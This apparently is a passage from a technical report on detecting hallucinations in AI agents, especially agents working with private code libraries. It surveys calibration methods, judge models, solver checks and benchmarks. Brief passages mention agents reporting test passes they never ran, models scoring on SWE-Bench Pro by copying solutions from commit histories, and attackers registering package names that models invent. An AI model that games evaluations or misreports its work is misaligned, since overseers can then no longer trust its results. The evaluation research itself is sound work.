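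Smaller changes have had less effect. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, and its success rate was 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4 Turbo, against a target of 85%. With only 100 tasks, the lower figure could be due to chance. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that coverage fell from 89.7% to 88.4% when the researchers moved from SQuAD to WikiText-103, and rose to 90.1% after they recalibrated on WikiText-103. Both text collections draw on Wikipedia, however, so this is a much smaller change than moving to a library the model has never seen.

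Wang, Tong and colleagues mention but don't use versions of conformal prediction that tolerate some change in the data. These versions are valid only when the new data is close enough to the calibration data, by a specified mathematical measure. Without labels from the private repository, the company would have little basis for judging how close its data is.

Labelling local examples restores the guarantee, and the formula needs only nine of them for an average error rate of 10%. But that average is taken over all the sets of examples the company might have labelled. For a particular calibration set with no tied scores, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. With 19 examples, coverage has about a 42% chance of being below 90% and an 8% chance of being below 80%.

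KnowNo deals with this by using a stricter threshold, chosen so that at least 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. The same formula gives these figures for a target of 90% coverage:

| Local examples | Threshold | Average coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest score | 90% | 39% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 90% | 42% |
| 44 | Largest score | 98% | 1% |
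| 100 | 97th smallest | 96% | 0.8% |
| 400 | 374th smallest | 93% | 0.9% |

44 examples are enough for 99% confidence, but the threshold has to be so lenient that the agent will ask a human more often than necessary. With 400 examples, it can stay much closer to the target. A company that wanted a 1% error rate, which would still mean many wrong refunds, would need at least 99 examples for the average guarantee and 459 for the guarantee with 99% confidence.

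These numbers are reliable only if the examples are independent and typical of the agent's future work. Forty-four questions about post_entry don't count as 44 examples of the whole library, and neither do 44 easy questions that an engineer had time to answer. If the company changes the model or the prompt, it has to recompute the scores but can reuse any labels that still fit the new options.

Local calibration can't make the model better at recognising the right function. Klassert concludes that probes for code still lose accuracy on real software projects, and the probabilities used here may too. If the 18th smallest local score were 0.97, the agent would have to keep every option with a probability of at least 0.03. It would meet its target, but an engineer would have to answer most of its questions.

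## Checking plans and claims against evidence and rules

The detectors described so far mostly measure the model, so they can all miss a mistake that the model makes confidently and repeatedly. Evidence and rules come from outside the model, so checking against them can catch such a mistake.

### Comparing claims with evidence

To check a text against evidence, software first splits it into short claims that can each be judged true or false separately. It searches a database or a set of documents for material about each claim. A model then classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or left unresolved by that material.

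In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%. The system retrieves the central bank's latest figure, 5.00%, and flags the model's statement.

Splitting matters because a checker can miss one false claim among true ones. Suppose the agent's note on the accounting library makes three claims: post_entry adds an entry to an account, it takes two arguments, and calling it again with the same arguments has no further effect. A checker that compares the whole note with the documentation may approve it, since most of it is right. A checker that takes the claims separately finds support for the first two and has to look in the documentation for the effect of repeated calls. It may find there that every call adds an entry, which contradicts the third claim. If the documentation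 doesn't cover repeated calls, the company has to decide whether to flag claims that lack support. Doing so would catch this error, but it would also flag every true claim that the documentation leaves out.

The reasons for a decision need checking as well as the decision. In another of Pesaranghader and Li's examples, a model correctly rejects a mortgage application but cites a ratio limit of 0.7 when the guidelines set 0.6. They suggest flagging such cases by sampling several chains of reasoning and measuring how much they vary. Like other resampling methods, this would miss the error if the model cited 0.7 every time, but comparing the number with the guidelines would catch it.

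Evidence can also be out of date. In Chakraborty and colleagues' petrol station example, the model queried the map correctly, but the map still listed a station that had closed. A checker with the same map would approve the destination. Similarly, documentation that nobody has updated since the accounting library stopped taking dollars would support the wrong call. An outdated source can also make a checker flag a correct answer, for example if the bank's system retrieved last year's interest rate.

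### Judge models

A judge model often performs the final step of an evidence check. It receives the output, instructions on what to look for and any available evidence, and it returns a label, usually with a justification. The judge mostly has to compare two texts if it has a good reference, but otherwise it relies on what it learned in training, which may include the same misconception that caused the error.

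*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared three judges with human annotators on 160 actions by agents that use websites, office software and code repositories. Each judge labelled each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy on hallucinated actions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 89.5% |
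| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.6% |

The differences in overall agreement are far too small to matter with 160 examples. The last column is a form of recall, so it doesn't show how many sound actions each judge wrongly flagged. The judges' labels are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran o4-mini twice more with random sampling, its labels matched its original ones 85% and 82% of the time.

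These judges are now old models. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge in Dasu and colleagues' experiment, agreed with human labels more often, but on a different and possibly easier task.

Newer judges can still raise many false alarms. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four leading models look for mistakes in coding agents' work. The newest judges flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. Some of these may have been real mistakes that the agent later fixed, but stopping every flagged run would have stopped nearly all of the successful ones.

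### Testing a plan with a solver

When a requirement can be written as an exact rule, a program can check it without a judge. Compilers and type checkers do this for code. *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) checks plans for stacking blocks with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical formulas.

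The language model proposes a plan, and the solver tests it against the constraints. If the plan fails, the solver produces a counterexample, a specific situation in which the plan breaks a constraint. The system adds the counterexample to the conversation, and the model proposes another plan.

Here is an invented example. Blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Let clear(x, t) mean that no block is on top of x after t steps. The robot may then move x onto y in the next step only if

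clear(x, t) ∧ (y = table ∨ clear(y, t))

In words, nothing may be on the block that the robot moves, and its destination must be either the table or a block with nothing on it. Suppose the model proposes two moves:

| Step | Position before the step | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Move B onto C | C is on A, and A and B are on the table | Passes, because B and C are both clear |
| Move A onto B | B is on C, C is on A, and A is on the table | Fails, because C is on A |

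Each move would create one of the two arrangements in the goal, but the plan fails because C is still on A when the robot tries to lift A. Given this counterexample, the model might propose moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Every step of the new plan passes, and the final position meets the goal.

A much simpler program could check this plan by stepping through it. A solver is more useful when some facts are unknown. Suppose the robot can't detect whether C is on A or on the table. The solver can look for a starting position that fits the known facts but makes the plan fail. Any such position is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the plan works from every starting position the constraints allow.

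This proof covers only the constraints in the formula. The formula above doesn't include weight, so the solver would accept a plan to lift a block too heavy for the arm. The solver also can't make the model write a valid plan, and the model may use up all its attempts without producing one.

### Running robot programs against temporal rules

A program with branches and loops has no fixed list of steps to check. RoboEval, a benchmark that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, therefore runs model-written robot programs in a simulator and checks whether the resulting events follow temporal rules, which restrict their order. The programs call functions such as pick, place and get_current_location, which have the same interface on every robot.

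Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Suppose a user tells a robot to ask Priya whether she wants tea and, if she does, to bring her mug from the kitchen to her office. An engineer could write these rules:

- The robot doesn't pick anything up until Priya answers.
- If she says yes, the mug is eventually in her office.
- If she says no, the robot never picks up the mug.

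The model writes a program to go to the office, ask the question, go to the kitchen, pick up the mug, return and put it down. The program never uses Priya's answer. The engineer runs it in two simulated worlds.

| Rule | Priya says yes | Priya says no |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer | Passes | Passes |
| If yes, deliver the mug | Passes | Doesn't apply |
| If no, leave the mug alone | Doesn't apply | Fails |

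An engineer who simulated only the first world would approve the program. The rules also need a time limit, because a robot that must deliver the mug "eventually" can't be shown to have failed if it might still deliver it later.

The same approach could catch the two less obvious errors in the accounting example. The rule would be that each refund creates exactly one ledger entry for the correct number of cents. Running the refund routine with a simulated ledger would reveal the 40-cent payment. If the simulated connection failed after the ledger recorded the entry, an automatic retry would create a second entry and break the rule. But somebody has to think of the rule and simulate the lost connection, and an engineer who believes the agent's note has little reason to do either.

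A simulator may also leave out failures that happen in the real world. If every simulated grasp succeeds, a program will pass even if it never checks whether the robot is holding the mug. A real arm sometimes fails, as it did in KnowNo's kitchen trials.

### Checking each step of an agent's work

Agents that work for many steps produce their own evidence as they go. A step can contradict something the agent read earlier, even if it looks fine by itself. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which concerns teams of agents in industrial work, gives a definition that combines evidence and rules. Let gₜ be what agent aₜ thinks or does at step t, Eₜ the evidence at that point, and K the constraints on the task. The step is a hallucination if

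gₜ ⊭ Eₜ or gₜ ⊭ K or gₜ ⊭ role(aₜ)

where ⊭ means "is not consistent with" and role(aₜ) is the agent's assigned job. A coding agent that reports passing tests it never ran would meet this definition. So would an agent whose job is to review refunds but which pays one itself, even if the payment is correct. The definition is strict, because it requires the evidence to contain or imply every claim. A lucky guess therefore counts as a hallucination.

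MIRAGE-Bench compares each of an agent's actions with the task instructions, the agent's history and its current observations. In one case, an agent had to send passwords to two colleagues. It sent Mike his message, then tried and failed to open a conversation with Mark. The agent proceeded as if it had switched conversations, although the screen still showed Mike's, and it sent Mark's password to Mike.

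Errors like this are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different route on each run. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped runs just before a risky decision and saved everything the agent had seen. They then gave the same snapshots to many models and had o4-mini judge each model's next action. GPT-4o hallucinated in 34% of snapshots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 29%, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, in 32%. The type of situation mattered much more than the model. GPT-4o hallucinated 59% of the time when the user's goal was impossible, but never when the only problem was a distracting pop-up.

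Newer models have since replaced all of these. The rates also don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers chose decisions that tend to cause hallucinations. A snapshot ends after one action, so it can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and recovered.

### Finding the first faulty step

An engineer who wants to repair an agent needs to know where it went wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right:

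t* = min {t : correcting step t leads to the right answer}

Suppose the accounting agent reads outdated documentation at step 2, writes a call that passes dollars at step 5, and reports success at step 8. Correcting step 5 would fix the refund, but so would giving the agent the current documentation at step 2. Step 2 is therefore the responsible step.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, find a similar definition too narrow, partly because an agent can make errors and still complete its task.

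AgentHallu contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps per run. In 443 of them, the final answer was plausible but wrong. Judges had to decide whether each run contained a hallucination and, if so, identify the step that caused it. The F1 score in the table is the average of the scores for runs with and without hallucinations.

| Judge | F1 for whole runs | Correct step | Correct step for tool-use errors |
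|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.5 | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6 | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6 | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1 | 19.0% | 7.8% |

GPT-5 classified 70.6% of the runs correctly, only moderately better than the 64% it would have got by calling every run hallucinated. On tool-use errors, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, it found the responsible step less often than random guessing would. This is a problem for coding agents, since passing dollars to post_entry is a wrong-argument error.

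Showing the judge one step at a time and stopping when it reported a hallucination raised GPT-5's step accuracy to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of 11 or more.

These scores are probably lower than the judges would get on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully agreed. Those runs were presumably easier. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the step only 78% of the time. They were helped by explanations that GPT-5 and Gemini drafted, which may have biased the labels slightly towards those two models.

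The annotators also had to judge whether correcting a step would have changed the result. Shen and colleagues tested something close to this by restarting two open-weight coding agents from intermediate points in their failed runs and estimating the probability of success from each point. If that probability stays near 60% through step 4 and drops to 5% after step 5, then step 5 caused the failure, even if earlier steps looked wrong.

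Judges were poor at finding such steps. For 66% of the mistakes they labelled, the probability of success didn't fall at that step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Judges from different model families chose the same step in 21 of 57 cases. The judges were asked about the first mistake, so some of their answers may still have been correct. An agent can make a real mistake that it usually repairs, so the first mistake may not be the step that caused the failure.

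Scores also depend on how errors are labelled and which answers count as correct. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found that judges were much more accurate when answers one step away from the labelled step were also accepted. It suggests that some judges name the step where an error becomes visible, while the label marks the decision that caused it. *RecordRoute* (2026) is stricter, requiring answers to identify the responsible agent and the type of error as well as the step. Scores on these benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

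Finding one faulty step may not be enough to repair the agent. The failed runs used to train a detector in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) averaged 2.8 incorrect steps on software repair tasks and 7.5 on command-line tasks.

Better-organised checking seems to help. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels harmful errors in 2,790 runs by agents that search for information and write up what they find. Its detector checks whether each claim is supported and which later claims depend on it. The detector located errors more accurately than a model given the whole run in one prompt. This method is essentially evidence checking, with the agent's earlier steps included in the evidence.

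### Some errors cause more crashes than others

These accuracy figures all weight missed errors equally. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much the consequences of errors differ. They corrupted the information that a simulated car's perception system sent to its controller. The injected errors didn't come from a foundation model, but a foundation model that describes the road to a controller could make several of the same ones.

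The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way passed in front of it. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, and they report odds ratios. The odds of a collision are its probability divided by the probability of no collision, and an odds ratio of 2 means the error doubled those odds. The last column is calculated from the paper's regression results, which imply a collision rate of about 1.3% without injected errors.

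| Injected error | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Approximate collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a real car | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | 6.0% |
| Rotated positions | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | 3.2% |
| Reporting a nonexistent car | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | 2.8% |
| Delayed information | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | 2.3% |
| Wrong distances | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | 1.9% |

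The result for wrong distances is not statistically significant, and its wide interval leaves room for either no effect or a substantial one.

These figures understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs, because many of the runs with "injected errors" had none. In half of the test conditions, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the software introduced a lasting error. The probability was set between 1% and 50%, and on average about 18% of those runs had an error. Across all conditions, the odds ratio was 8.53 at the 50% setting, while the 1% and 5% settings had no significant effect. This pattern is good evidence that the injected errors caused the extra collisions.

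The study's other safety measure, the average minimum distance to another car, is harder to trust. It was 8.62 metres without injected errors and 1.73 metres shorter in the conditions with lasting errors. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the affected runs would have had to lose about 9.5 metres on average, which is more than the entire 8.62 metres. Something other than the injected errors must therefore have contributed to the difference.

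Nascimento and colleagues tested one junction with a simplified controller, so the ranking of errors could change on another road or with a different controller. At that junction, rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect. When the missing or invented car was third in line, the odds fell to about a quarter of the baseline.

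Still, the results expose a gap in the earlier rule that every object the model reports must appear in the sensor data. This rule can catch a nonexistent car, but it can't catch the most dangerous error in these tests, which was leaving out a real car. To catch omissions, the engineers would also need to require the model to report every relevant object in the sensor data. Even then, the check would miss a car that the sensors failed to detect.

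## What is missing when the code is private

Checking an output against evidence or rules requires something to compare it with, such as a document, a formula, a simulator or a record of the agent's earlier steps. When the code is private, the person checking may have none of these.

Gao and colleagues list private codebases as an open challenge in their survey. They argue that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it has had little exposure to the code, and that the lack of public data makes these hallucinations harder to detect and correct. Michael Pradel, a software engineering researcher at the University of Stuttgart, similarly says in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* (Communications of the ACM) that hallucination is much more likely in private code because the models "don't know the facts about their code base".

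"Private" covers several separate problems, though, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### Four absences and three parties

The model hasn't seen the code, so the agent couldn't have learned from its training that the accounting library has a function named post_entry or that the function takes amounts in cents. This makes errors more common, but it doesn't by itself make them harder to catch.

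Without access to the private code, a checker has no reference to compare the model's output against. An engineer with the library's source code can search it for add_entry and find that it isn't there, while anyone else has to guess. Even the source code is only a partial reference, because it shows what post_entry does but not what the company wanted, such as whether a customer should get 40 dollars or 30.

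The program and its tests might not run outside the company's network, because company software often depends on internal databases, passwords and services. Even inside the company, a refund routine might run only against the live ledger, so testing it would send someone real money.

Labelled errors are scarce in private codebases. Training a probe requires examples of wrong outputs, and so does estimating a detector's recall. But a company's repository mostly contains code that its engineers accepted, and they may not have kept the drafts they rejected.

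These gaps affect the code's owner, the model's developer and outside evaluators differently. Outside evaluators might be academics or auditors who want to know how often the agent hallucinates.

| | Code's owner | Model's developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's exposure to the code | None, unless the owner trains a model on it | None, unless the owner supplies the code | Usually can't find out what the model has seen |
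| Reference | Has the source code, but perhaps no written specification | Lacks it | Lacks it unless the owner grants access |
| Running the program | Possible if the owner has a safe test environment | Impossible without the owner's systems | Impossible without the owner's systems |
| Labelled errors | Few, but can collect more | Many from public code, few or none from this library | Few or none from this library |

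The code's owner has most of what a black-box check needs. The model's developer has the hidden states but lacks the private library needed to test them. If the accounting company uses a closed model, neither side can compare a probe's scores with the facts about post_entry unless one of them shares some of what it has. The company could avoid this by running an open model. Pradel notes that companies with enough resources may also develop models trained on their own code, while others have to use existing models. An outside evaluator depends on the code's owner for nearly everything, unless the two agree on some form of confidential evaluation.

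### Rare APIs in older models

CloudAPIBench provided early evidence that models do worse with unfamiliar interfaces. It contains 622 short Python tasks that each need one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted how often each API appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They counted a call as valid if its name and arguments fitted a dummy function with the same signature as the real one. The table gives the share of valid calls for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and for StarCoder2-3B, a small open model trained on The Stack v2.

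| Occurrences of the API in The Stack v2 | GPT-4o | StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.7% | 84.4% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 37.3% |
| 0 to 10 | 38.6% | 11.6% |

Rare APIs may also be harder for other reasons, although the researchers chose APIs of varied complexity for each group to limit this.

Putting the exact API specification in the prompt raised StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls over all the tasks from 42% to 87%. With a retrieval system that found the right page only half the time, valid calls to rare APIs rose from 12% to 46%, but valid calls to common ones fell from 84% to 67%, apparently because irrelevant pages interfered with what the model had learned in training. GPT-4o reached only 48% on rare APIs with retrieved documentation.

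These models are now old, and the measure is lenient. A call that passes dollars to post_entry would count as valid because it has the right name and number of arguments.

### Exact specifications are not enough

Most programs need several calls that work together. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write such programs with an unfamiliar library when they have exactly the documentation they need.

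NumbaEval and NdonnxEval are sets of tasks written for two Python libraries that first appeared in June 2024. NumbaEval has 187 tasks for numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics cards, and NdonnxEval has 169 for ndonnx, which builds machine-learning models from array operations. The average task requires 6.7 of the library's APIs in NumbaEval and 4.6 in NdonnxEval, and has about nine tests.

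In the "vanilla" condition, the model received no documentation. In the "oracle" condition, the prompt included the signature and a description of every API the task required, which ruled out retrieval errors. The researchers report pass@1, the probability that a single generated program passes all of a task's tests, which they estimated from ten programs per task.

| Model | NumbaEval, vanilla | NumbaEval, oracle | NdonnxEval, vanilla | NdonnxEval, oracle |
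|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 20.4% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.9% | 44.2% | 28.0% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.95% | 39.04% | 27.2% | 37.9% |

DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the four models, failed about 60% of the time even when given every specification it needed. The vanilla scores are above zero partly because a model can solve some tasks by writing equivalent code itself instead of using the library.

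In one failed program, DeepSeek-Coder had to multiply an array by a number. The function ndonnx.multiply requires at least one of its inputs to be an ndonnx array, and the prompt included both this rule and the function that converts ordinary arrays. The model still called multiply without converting the input. In another failed program, it called ndonnx.where with one argument, although the signature in the prompt had three.

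Zhang and colleagues also measured how three small models used the libraries. On NdonnxEval, specifications cut the share of library calls to nonexistent functions from 26.3% to 1.6% on average. The prompt also included a statement that the model had all the APIs it needed, which probably helped. But the programs used only 47% of the required APIs, up from 21%. On NumbaEval, nonexistent calls fell from 8.3% to 2.4%, while calls with the wrong arguments rose from 1.0% to 2.6%.

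The errors that good documentation prevents are mostly the ones that are easiest to detect. An agent with the accounting library's documentation would probably stop writing add_entry, but it might still pass amounts in dollars. A detector that only looks up names would then find almost no errors.

#### How much documentation helps

*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmarks with three other models. The two papers share some authors, so the repeat isn't fully independent.

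| Model | NumbaEval, vanilla | NumbaEval, oracle | NdonnxEval, vanilla | NdonnxEval, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.9% | 53.5% | 24.3% | 51.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 52.4% | 56.7% | 34.9% | 56.2% |

Documentation raised scores by 21 to 33 points on NdonnxEval but by at most 4.3 on NumbaEval. Li and colleagues explain that many NumbaEval tasks contain strong hints about general graphics-card programming, so larger models can solve some of them without knowing the library. The small gains on NumbaEval are therefore weaker evidence about private libraries than they seem.

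The scores also depend on the test set-up. Without documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 26.1% on NumbaEval in this study but 16.0% in Zhang and colleagues' study. Even with exact specifications, no model in either study reached 57% on either benchmark. We can be fairly confident that documentation alone wasn't enough for these models, but much less confident about how much it helps.

Li and colleagues sort the remaining failures into three levels. A model may misuse a single API, for example by calling Python's len function on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support it. It may use each API properly but pass data of the wrong shape from one to the next. Or it may choose the wrong method, as when a program meant to scale each row to a given average used the row's sum instead. That program called only real functions and produced no error until a test checked its result.

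In practice, a company would also have to find the right documentation. Three retrieval systems that Zhang and colleagues tested found only 19% to 23% of the required APIs on NdonnxEval and 4% to 10% on NumbaEval.

When the researchers added the source code of every required API to the specifications, 12 of 16 scores got worse. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 on NumbaEval fell from 25.0% to 5.1%, perhaps because so much code distracted a small model. Fine-tuning the model on the library's source code cut its score from 16.0% to 2.4%. A checker can still use the source code, since looking up a name doesn't require understanding the whole library.

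#### Practice with the library

PriCoder, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, trains the model on examples of the library in use. The model first writes small tasks and solutions from a few API specifications at a time, favoring APIs that have few examples so far. It then combines existing examples into harder ones. PriCoder discards any example that doesn't parse, fails tests the model wrote for it, or is rated unrealistic or wrong by a judge model, and trains the model on the rest.

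This raised Qwen2.5-Coder's pass@1 from 23.4% to 48.0% on NdonnxEval and from 16.0% to 35.6% on NumbaEval, with no documentation in the prompt. Preparing the ndonnx examples and training on them took 16 to 28 hours on a server with eight graphics cards, depending on the model.

PriCoder addresses the model's unfamiliarity with a private library, but only if the owner has specifications and can run the library. It filters its examples mainly by running them, and depending on the model, only 15% to 44% of the ndonnx examples that parsed also passed their tests. Li and colleagues' system, MemCoder, has the same requirement. It leaves the model unchanged and keeps a memory of what worked and what failed when earlier programs ran. Adding it to ordinary retrieval raised pass@1 by 18 points on average, but a company without tests would have little to put in the memory.

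A company that can run its library might also use PriCoder's rejected examples as labelled errors for a detector. Some labels would be wrong, because a faulty test or the judge can reject a good program. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 examples that had passed their tests but that the judge had rejected, and found that 14 were valid.

### Recent public libraries as stand-ins

Both studies used public libraries because company libraries are usually closed and often need proprietary systems to run. To check that ndonnx and numba-cuda were unfamiliar, Zhang and colleagues gave three small models the name of each API and asked for its exact signature. The best model was right 0.2% of the time for ndonnx and 7.3% for numba-cuda, and some correct answers may have been guesses about very simple functions. This is good evidence that the libraries were unfamiliar to those three models, but it doesn't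 cover DeepSeek-V3 or the larger Llama, which may have been trained on early versions of the libraries.

Whether a library is unfamiliar also depends on the model. In *Option-GRPO*, a single-author paper from the company Cerby, Kadam (2026) trains Qwen3-32B to use 12 software development kits (libraries and tools for building on a particular product) and reports a pass@1 of 61.4%. Kadam describes the kits as unseen, but a model with a later training cut-off may have seen some of them. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a 2026 frontier model, so their results don't show how well such a model would use a library it had never seen. It would probably do better, since it is better at programming generally, but how much better is unknown.

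A new public library can also resemble an old one. Several ndonnx functions, including where, multiply and asarray, share their names with functions in NumPy, Python's most popular array library. These shared names help a model guess, but some of its guesses are wrong. One program in Li and colleagues' study called ndonnx.average, which doesn't exist, although NumPy has an average function. The accounting agent made the same kind of mistake with add_entry. A private library with stranger conventions could cause more such errors or fewer, depending on whether the model detects that it is guessing.

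The biggest difference is that a public stand-in is missing only one of the four things that private code is missing. Zhang and colleagues chose libraries that had usable documentation and ran in a standard environment, and their annotators wrote tests for every task. A company's accounting library may have no documentation or tests and run only on the company's servers.

### Private code in SWE-Bench Pro

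Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, obtained real private code through partnerships with startups. Its benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* tests whether coding agents can change existing software projects, using 1,865 tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects, and the commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 startups' private codebases. The remaining 858 tasks also come from open-source projects, but Scale AI keeps them secret to check later whether models have overfitted to the public set.

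Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale AI concludes that private codebases give a more realistic measure of how well a model generalises.

GPT-5's drop of 8.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. For Claude Opus 4.1, the interval includes zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger for both models, because tasks from the same codebase tend to be similar.

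Even a real drop may not be due to privacy. The commercial projects differ from the public ones in many ways, and their tasks may be harder. Task quality could also explain the drop. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark, but OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, many of the faulty tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading.

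Suppose a model solves 30% of sound tasks and no broken ones. It would score 21% on a set where 30% of the tasks are broken and 15% on a set where half are. That six-point gap would have nothing to do with privacy. The effect could also run the other way if the commercial tasks are in better condition. The Decoder adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. Such copying raises scores without any improvement in programming.

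An agent's set-up can affect its score more than whether the tasks are public or private. On Scale AI's project page, GPT-5 solves 36.3% of the public tasks with high reasoning effort, no cost limit and up to 250 turns, which is 13 points above its public score in the comparison with private code. A fair comparison must therefore use the same set-up for both sets.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are models from 2025. Morph, a software vendor, reported that on September 14, 2026, Scale AI's standardised public leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or several other recent models. Without a standardised public score, we can't tell whether the gap between public and private code has narrowed for these newer models.

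SWE-Bench Pro also leaves out much of what makes private code difficult to check, because the agent can read the project it is changing and Scale AI has tests to judge the result. A task may fail because of an invented function, an ordinary bug or an unfinished change, so the score doesn't measure how often the agent hallucinates.

### What public training data can tell us

In their result about birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate a pretrained model's errors from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Such facts are a sign that the data missed many others. The result might seem to apply directly to private code.

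This estimate assumes that the questions come from the same source as the training data. Questions about the accounting library don't meet that assumption because none of its facts are in public data, so the number of rare facts in public code can't be used to estimate the error rate on them. Some private names are also easier to guess than birthdays because they follow conventions, and an engineer can put the documentation in the prompt. The result therefore applies to private code only by analogy. It would apply more directly if the company pretrained a model on its own repositories, because a function that appears once in them would be more like a birthday that appears once in the training data.

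When a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for a particular name or sentence. Jain and colleagues' counts from The Stack v2 show that such searches can help predict where a model will struggle. A search can also suggest where an error came from. If add_entry appears thousands of times in other companies' public code, the agent probably learned the name there.

But an output can match the training data and still be wrong. Those thousands of functions belong to other libraries, and the accounting library has no such function. The claim about safe retries could match the documentation of many payment systems word for word and still be false here. Training data also contain mistakes and instructions for old versions.

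Finding no match is equally inconclusive. The correct name, post_entry, might not appear in the data because the company never published it. A detector that flagged every unmatched name would then reject the right function and accept the wrong one. An outside evaluator can use such a search to judge whether the model has probably seen a library, but the search can't replace the library as a reference.

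Public package registries have a related problem. In the Communications of the ACM article, the security researcher Joseph Spracklen explains that an attacker can look for package names that models often invent and publish malicious software under those names. The invented names then pass a check against the master list of packages. Spracklen recommends curated lists of packages known to be safe.

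### Learning from accepted code alone

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that a detector trained only on correct examples can't, in general, learn to flag everything else. The accounting company would face this problem if it had thousands of accepted calls to post_entry but no record of any wrong ones.

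Let K be the set of all correct outputs and G the set of outputs the model can produce. Under this definition, the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector isn't given K, only a collection of sets that includes K. It receives examples from K one at a time and, after each, outputs whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, after some point, all its answers are correct.

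Karbasi and colleagues show that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is as hard as language identification, an older problem in which a learner must work out which language in a collection of possible languages its examples come from. For many such collections, no learner can do this.

Suppose the accounting library accepts either every positive account number or only those up to some limit. The agent uses every positive number, so it hallucinates if there is a limit. The detector has seen correct calls with account numbers up to 500. If it reports that 500 is the limit, the next example might be 501. If it reports that there is no limit, the remaining examples might never go above 500, and it would be wrong. The examples can stay at or below 500 until the detector switches to reporting a limit and then go higher, and this can happen again at every new maximum. Whatever rule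 the detector follows, some order of examples either leaves it with the wrong answer or makes it keep changing its answer forever.

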